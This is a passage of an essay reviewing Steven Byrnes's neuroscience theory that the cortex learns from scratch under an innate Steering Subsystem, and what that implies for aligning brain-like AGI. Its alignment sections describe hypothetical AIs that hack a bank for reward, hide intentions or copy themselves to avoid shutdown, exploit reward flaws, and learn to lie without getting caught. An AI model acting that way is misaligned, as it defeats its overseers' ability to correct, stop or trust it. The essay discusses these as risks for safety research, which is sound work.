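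He supports uniformity itself partly with anatomy. The older, three-layered cortex blends gradually into the six-layered kind. If the two ran unrelated algorithms, he argues, there would be no useful halfway stages between them, just as no series of working programs leads from one that sorts a list to one that solves logic puzzles. But a learning algorithm can change gradually. For example, an engineer can shrink some of a network's layers to nothing and still have a network that learns at every step. Jan, the neuroscience-trained reader who questioned his definition, replied that regions of cortex also differ in how they develop, and that hardly anyone believes in literal uniformity, though Byrnes doesn't believe in it either.

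The cortex could also be uniform without learning from scratch. Two copies of a transformer can run the same algorithm and keep learning, even if one starts with weights trained on text and the other with weights trained on images. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" believe something like this about the cortex, with evolution supplying useful starting weights. Byrnes rejects this idea, but uniformity alone is not a reason to reject it.

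Byrnes could still argue that the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. But in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that much animal behavior is innate and that the genome encodes the wiring in compressed form, as rules for building circuits. A short rule can produce a great many connections. Byrnes objects that the paper treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ completely from the brainstem. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that compressed rules leave the cortex blank.

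### Random wiring

Byrnes's remaining argument, which develops his 2020 point about random recoding, is meant to rule out pretraining. It depends on pattern separation, in which a brain mixes a few input signals into many sparse ones so that similar inputs activate different neurons.

Suppose there are eight input lines. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in one situation, and lines 2, 3, 4 and 5 are active in another. The two patterns share three of their four active lines, which makes them easy to confuse. Now suppose the lines feed 56 small neurons, one for each possible set of three lines, and each neuron fires only when all three of its lines are active. Each situation activates four of these neurons, and the two situations share only one of the four, the neuron connected to lines 2, 3 and 4.

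An engineer would probably train this extra layer rather than keep it fixed. Byrnes suspects that evolution kept it fixed because it is hard for neurons to send error signals back through several layers, while training a single layer is easy. Jan thought Byrnes was too dismissive of recent models in which neurons do something close to backpropagation, the method engineers use.

Byrnes thinks that in a real brain, each small neuron receives a random selection of nearby inputs. Neuron 17 might get inputs 2, 3 and 4 in one animal and inputs 1, 6 and 8 in its identical twin. If the genome gave neuron 17 a strong connection to some later neuron, that later neuron would respond to different things in the two animals. The later stage therefore has to learn what its inputs mean, and natural selection can't remove that need by adjusting the starting connections.

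The evidence for random wiring is best for the fruit fly's Kenyon cells, which are thought to separate patterns in a learning center called the mushroom body. Genetically identical flies have different Kenyon cell connections, although some inputs are more likely to mix than others. For the cerebellum, Byrnes argues mostly from the number of cells. An adult has about 50 billion granule cells, and he finds it hard to imagine that the genome specifies the exact connections of each. But a building rule of the kind Zador describes might specify them. Byrnes says he isn't sure about vertebrates.

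The case is weakest for the cortex, which matters most to the hypothesis. Many cortical areas have granule cells in layer 4, which receives much of the incoming signal, but motor cortex lacks them. Jan also pointed out that sensory areas contain orderly maps, so neighboring granule cells respond to similar things. Evolution could therefore preset coarse distinctions, though local randomness keeps it from presetting fine ones. For example, if lines 1 to 4 carried signals from the left side of the visual field and mixed only with each other, a neuron connected to that whole group would respond to things on the left in every animal, however the individual cells happened to be arranged.

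Jan added that the connections from layer 4 to the layers above it aren't random, because they target particular parts of the receiving neurons. Jan acknowledged that learning could have produced that order. It is therefore important to know what the cortex is like before an animal sees anything.

### The visual cortex before sight

Jan's example was the neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, even in animals whose eyelids researchers have sewn shut. Those animals also have an orderly map of the retina. Eyes have always had edges to see, so Jan asked why evolution wouldn't build such neurons in. The review *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that neurons in the mouse visual cortex are tuned to the direction of movement as soon as the eyes open, even in mice raised in the dark.

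Jan agreed with Byrnes that retinal waves matter. Blocking them badly disrupts the visual cortex, and mice bred to have less coordinated waves fail to track moving stripes.

However, one experiment is hard to explain as learning. Hagihara and colleagues reported in *Neuronal activity is not required for the initial formation and maturation* (2015) that neurons in the visual cortex of mice became selective for angles even when they were genetically silenced throughout development. Only later changes to this selectivity needed spontaneous activity. A cortex can hardly learn from retinal waves if its neurons aren't firing, so the initial selectivity seems innate.

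This orientation selectivity may not originate in the cortex, though. In *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells*, Vidyasagar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2015) silenced the cortex of cats and recorded from the fibers that bring it visual signals. They trace the selectivity of cortical neurons to biases already present in that input. If the same is true of mice, the cortex receives somewhat organized data and contributes little of its own at first.

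Otherwise, the mouse experiment shows that some edge detectors are built in. This contradicts Byrnes's claim of random starting values, but it fits his looser definition as long as the animal gets no use from the detectors. Jan said that animals can already find their way around when their eyes open, which seems to be such a use. But Byrnes noted in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* that rats with no cortex can swim to a platform they can see and climb onto it, so a young animal may not need its cortex to find its way around either. An experiment would do much more damage to his view if silencing the visual cortex removed a newly useful ability in animals that had no earlier retinal activity to learn from.

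### Modules, genes and the state of opinion

The best-known opponents of a blank cortex are evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Byrnes thinks the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum would also disagree with him. Pinker once wrote that psychologists should assume that children and adults have identical cognitive mechanisms until the data force them to think otherwise. Blumberg and Adolph think the data now force psychologists to drop that assumption, because the brain mechanisms behind a baby's behavior change so much. Their argument weakens the case for adult-like modules at birth, but it doesn't rule out modules that mature later. Byrnes likes evolutionary psychology as a subject but thinks its current practitioners have the wrong framework.

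In 2022, Geoffrey Miller, also an evolutionary psychologist, used behavior genetics to criticize shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that adopts Byrnes's assumption of a locally random cortex. Miller pointed out that genes influence how people differ on psychological traits, that this influence tends to grow with age, and that genes also influence the structure of the cortex. If people learned their values from scratch, one might expect the influence of genes to fade with experience.

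Byrnes accepts the findings and expects the same pattern. He thinks people inherit different reward functions, which make different things feel good or bad, and need time to find the ways of living that suit them. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose genes make authoritarian ideas appealing. If she has a sheltered childhood and never hears such ideas, she won't hold them, but as an adult she is much more likely to come across them and be drawn to them. As for the structure of the cortex, he already thinks its large-scale wiring is innate and biases each region toward learning certain patterns.

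This partly answers the objection, because heritability measures how closely differences between people follow differences in their genes, not which part of the brain those genes affect. But Byrnes doesn't know what kind of innate reward would draw someone to authoritarianism, which he calls an important open question.

Some other researchers share Byrnes's view. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly said in an interview that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes expects that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George would mostly agree. The closest match he has found is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, which divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" parts along a similar border. Many researchers who build computer models of the cortex also have them learn from scratch, though they may do this as much because it is convenient as because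 they believe the real cortex does.

Byrnes concludes that his view is "not too far outside the mainstream", while Jan thought that most neuroscientists would raise enough objections to make it controversial. Both could be right, since few neuroscientists seem to be working on the question in this form. When Byrnes asked a veteran of the field for a current reference on the evidence, the veteran recommended a book from 1996, which Byrnes had already read.

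## How innate circuits steer learning, and what follows for AI alignment

A human cortex learns to handle language and office politics, while a squirrel's learns to bury nuts. If both start without useful content and run similar learning algorithms, something else must explain most of the difference. Byrnes thinks it is the Steering Subsystem, which rewards the two animals for different things, much as one machine-learning program can master either chess or Go depending on the data and rewards it gets.

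Anyone who builds a brain-like AI will have to write the steering part themselves. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write one that would make the AI care about people.

### Innate rules, a mouse and a debt

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the innate part of the brain to what software engineers call business logic, which is code that meets specific practical requirements. Tax software might attach a certain form whenever a company is in California or Texas, because those states require it. Similarly, the genome has to specify which muscles an animal contracts to vomit and that it gets goosebumps when cold. A single rule can have many effects. When an animal is underfed, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain.

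Some innate reactions don't involve the cortex. This makes sense if an animal needs the behavior from birth, or if one mistake would be fatal, as when a mouse has to escape an approaching bird. From below, the bird looks like a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field. The genome can build a detector for such blobs in the brainstem and connect it directly to the circuit for running away. The visual cortex learns patterns in whatever the mouse sees, so it might also learn to recognize these blobs. But it might not, and even if it does, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them, and therefore can't connect those neurons to the escape circuit.

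Byrnes concludes that an animal needs two systems for processing vision and smell as well as taste, one that learns and one that is innate. He thinks each does something the other can't, since no innate detector could have evolved for the smell of one particular tree. The neuroscientist David Linden, in *The Accidental Mind*, instead treats this duplication as a sign of evolution's clumsy design. Fruit flies also send smells to a learning center and to a separate region for innate responses. However, two pathways could be useful even if the cortex started with some knowledge, because the brainstem reacts faster.

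Now suppose a man realizes he can't repay a loan shark. He is terrified, although nothing around him looks, sounds or smells dangerous. Byrnes lists debt, along with grades, popularity and soy sauce, among the concepts that the Steering Subsystem doesn't have. Like the unfairly shared cookies, the debt exists in the man's brain only as a learned pattern, which the genome could not have connected to fear.

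### How learned concepts reach innate circuits

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes input from many neurons in the cortex and learns to predict one signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps. The Steering Subsystem then sends back a correction, and inputs that didn't help the prediction lose their influence. The genome only has to specify where the predictor sends its output, not what the inputs mean. If the man has learned that loan sharks injure people who don't pay, thinking about the debt can activate a predictor of pain or fear, and an innate circuit can respond.

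Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter he last revised in March 2025. Between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, its brainstem sends a training signal whenever it detects something roughly mother-like. The signal trains a predictor reserved for the mother to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. After that, the signal stops and the predictor keeps its settings permanently. Innate circuits can then reward the gosling for staying near that object. Byrnes finds this explanation plausible, but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know if it is correct.

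In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone discusses evidence for the wider theory, including that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning center. We would expect this if the fly trained many predictors separately. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. These regions would need that variety if they contained many specialized rules. But the finding is about how much innate machinery these regions have, and doesn't show that the cortex has none.

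Marblestone calls the theory a "remarkable synthesis" but "far from validated in its details", and he thinks testing it would take huge brain-mapping projects. His sympathy is unsurprising, because he already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, and Byrnes thanks him as one of his collaborators and test readers.

### The difference from the "triune brain"

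Byrnes calls the "triune brain" theory "rubbish", though he admits that his own division of the brain into a clever learner and a set of instincts resembles it. Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that a limbic system was added on top of a reptilian brain, followed by a neocortex that made humans intelligent. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

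In Byrnes's version, the two parts are equally old. Early vertebrates had simple learning and steering systems, and both became more elaborate. Their proportions also changed. The telencephalon, which overlaps heavily with the Learning Subsystem, makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain, 51 percent of a chicken's, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's and 87 percent of a human's. Byrnes takes this as a sign that flexible intelligence requires a large learning system.

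Byrnes thinks all motives come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem, whereas people who talk about a "lizard brain" tend to blame it for their urges and credit the neocortex with their ideals. If someone goes on a hunger strike for freedom, both the desire to eat and the desire for freedom depend on innate drives. A world-model can predict what will happen, but something else has to make one outcome feel better than another. He points out that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero.

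### Why programmers can't simply choose an AI's goals

Byrnes begins his argument about AI by predicting that someone will reverse-engineer the cortex's learning algorithm, or reinvent something similar, and use it to build AGI. He expects this AGI to plan with a learned world-model and to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that bring reward.

If an AGI learns from scratch, its world-model will be an enormous collection of unlabeled patterns. One of them may eventually correspond to "act ethically", but the programmers won't have put it there and won't know where it is. They do write the reward function, and they can easily base it on a bank balance, because a computer can read one, but nobody knows how to write code that measures whether an action is ethical.

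Rewards that are easy to measure leave out much of what people want. An AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance may do useful work at first, but once it is capable enough, it may borrow money or hack the bank's website. Today, programmers respond to such behavior by turning the program off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to stop working when an AI can plan around it. An AI that expects its programmers to interfere could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere, just as a person who thinks the cafeteria might be closed packs a lunch. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to do so, because most long-term goals are easier to achieve if nobody shuts you down.

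This shows that giving an AI a particular goal is difficult, but not that it's impossible. The same difficulty applied to evolution, and most people still care about others. Programmers also have options that evolution lacked. For example, they could have a second AI judge the first one's behavior and set the reward, although a capable AI that tries hard to win approval might find the judge's mistakes.

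Byrnes has met a number of people who expect interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to solve the problem by finding the concepts inside the AI. He has four objections. Some of what an AI learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming. Researchers may be able to understand one entry in the world-model through careful study, but there will be millions. The AI will also keep learning, so they would have to keep pausing it to check what has changed. A company that did this would lose to a more careless competitor.

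These are good reasons not to expect a complete account of an AI's mind. They are less convincing against a plan to find and monitor a few important concepts, such as deception. The millions of other entries would matter less, though a concept could still change after researchers found it. Byrnes is open to using interpretability as part of a plan but objects to relying on it alone.

### Which drives an AI would have

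Byrnes divides the innate drives an AGI could have into three groups. The first contains the drives that general intelligence requires. These probably include curiosity, at least until the AI learns that exploring is useful. They may also include an attraction to people and language, since an AI with only curiosity might study the shapes of clouds indefinitely.

The second group contains all other human drives, from hunger to compassion and guilt. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't depend on normal social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths can make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics without caring about being ethical. He acknowledges that they have some social instincts, such as finding people more interesting to manipulate than toys. So the example shows that a mind can be intelligent without much compassion, but not that it can be intelligent without any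 social drives.

The last group contains any drives that programmers might invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to combine these with the drives that intelligence requires, because that is the quickest way to build an impressive product. They won't include compassion by default, because nobody knows how the brain produces it and the AI will work without it. He therefore expects the first brain-like AGIs to have motives unlike those of any human or animal.

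Jeff Hawkins, whose writings helped lead Byrnes to the two-part picture, sees much less danger. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex has no goals of its own, and that greed and self-preservation come from older parts of the brain, which he isn't trying to copy. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone might be as harmless as a map on a table. But an AGI needs motives to do anything, so its safety depends on its steering system, and Hawkins says little about how to design one. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the neocortex and worries that the old brain will ruin our plans for a better future, but a neocortex without goals would have no such plans.

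### Two directions for alignment

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has worked on two general approaches, which he calls "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". He assessed both in his 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*.

To build controlled AGI, programmers would try to shape the AI's desires directly, so that it wanted to obey people, follow the law or design a better solar cell. But the AI would keep learning afterward, and as its concepts changed, the desire might come to mean something else. If the programmers instead let the reward function keep adjusting the AI's desires, the AI might learn to exploit flaws in the reward function.

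To build social-instinct AGI, developers would put something like human social instincts into the reward function. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, so Byrnes thinks this could work in principle. He mainly worries that these instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a society where no one has overwhelming power. An AGI might not stay in that position for long. Byrnes thinks both approaches have severe, possibly unsolvable problems.

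The second approach also requires knowing how social instincts work. In a blog version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes writes that this question had stumped him since 2019. His answer develops his early guess about jealousy. Suppose a predictor in someone's brain has learned to predict a cringe when that person gets punched in the stomach. Seeing someone else get punched activates a different but overlapping pattern in the cortex, so the predictor sends a weaker version of the same signal. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It gives the innate circuits some information about what another person feels, and they can respond by producing envy or pleasure at a rival's suffering.

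However, watching a punch doesn't hurt, so a predictor that learns from its mistakes should eventually stop responding to it. In the current version of the paper, from May 2026, Byrnes combines visual cues from the superior colliculus with learning in the amygdala. He adds brainstem signals that capture attention and change how fast other regions learn. Slowing learning at the right moments could keep the response from disappearing. He still calls the account a sketch.

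In 2025 Byrnes described two social drives that might matter for AI. He connects "Sympathy Reward" with compassion and "Approval Reward" with following norms and seeking status. In his account, drives like these can respond to thoughts as well as events. A person who has let a friend down feels especially guilty when imagining the friend's disappointment. By contrast, an AI punished only when caught lying may learn not to get caught. Byrnes also argued in 2025 that reward functions based only on outward behavior lead to scheming. But at the end of that year he still didn't know what an AGI with humanlike social instincts would do.

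Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He warns that even a perfect understanding of the human brain might not help anyone steer a superintelligence. If large language models can reach general intelligence by themselves, he thinks we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model.

### The challenge from language models

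Large language models also start with random weights and learn unlabeled concepts, but companies have had considerable success in getting them to follow instructions. This seems to count against Byrnes's argument. He replies in *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) that language models get most of their competence by imitation, whereas brains become competent through reinforcement learning. A model learns to predict the next word of human writing, and then produces its predictions as its own writing. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing in biology works like it. Children also copy adults, but he thinks they do it because they want to.

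A model that imitates people can pick up decent behavior without anyone writing a reward function for it. Byrnes thinks imitation also keeps language models from going far beyond what humans have already worked out. He expects brain-like AGI to be able to go further, but not to get decent behavior from imitation.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him and see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. Companies now also train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Byrnes still counts the results as language models, and his doubts remain. But this training blurs his distinction, because a model that gets more of its ability from reinforcement learning should be less limited by imitation and also less protected by it. In *Why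 we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he allows that a dangerous superintelligence could come out of language-model research. He claims only that it would be systematically different from today's models, and concedes that there is no direct evidence either way.

He has also had to restate his doubts about what language models can do. In 2025 he half-jokingly expected them to plateau "any day now". In June 2026 he said he regretted the word "plateau", because the models might keep improving at some things without ever becoming good at others. He noted that chess programs get stronger every year but aren't going to take over the world. His example of something language models can't do is founding a company and growing it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help.

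OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a harder case for him. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps. After the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too, but neither defined AGI.

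Figuring out an unfamiliar situation is close to what Byrnes thinks language models are bad at, so a nearly perfect score is strong evidence against the broad version of his doubt. It is weaker evidence that they could run a company for years, which would involve learning much more along the way. But Astra improved greatly by keeping its earlier reasoning, without any change to its weights, so stored reasoning may replace some of the continual learning that Byrnes considers essential.

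Byrnes still holds this view. On December 4, 2026, in the latest *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), he wrote that the brain's main learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful, and that he is still working on the threat he began with in 2019. In January 2026, his best guess was that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he said it could be sooner or later.
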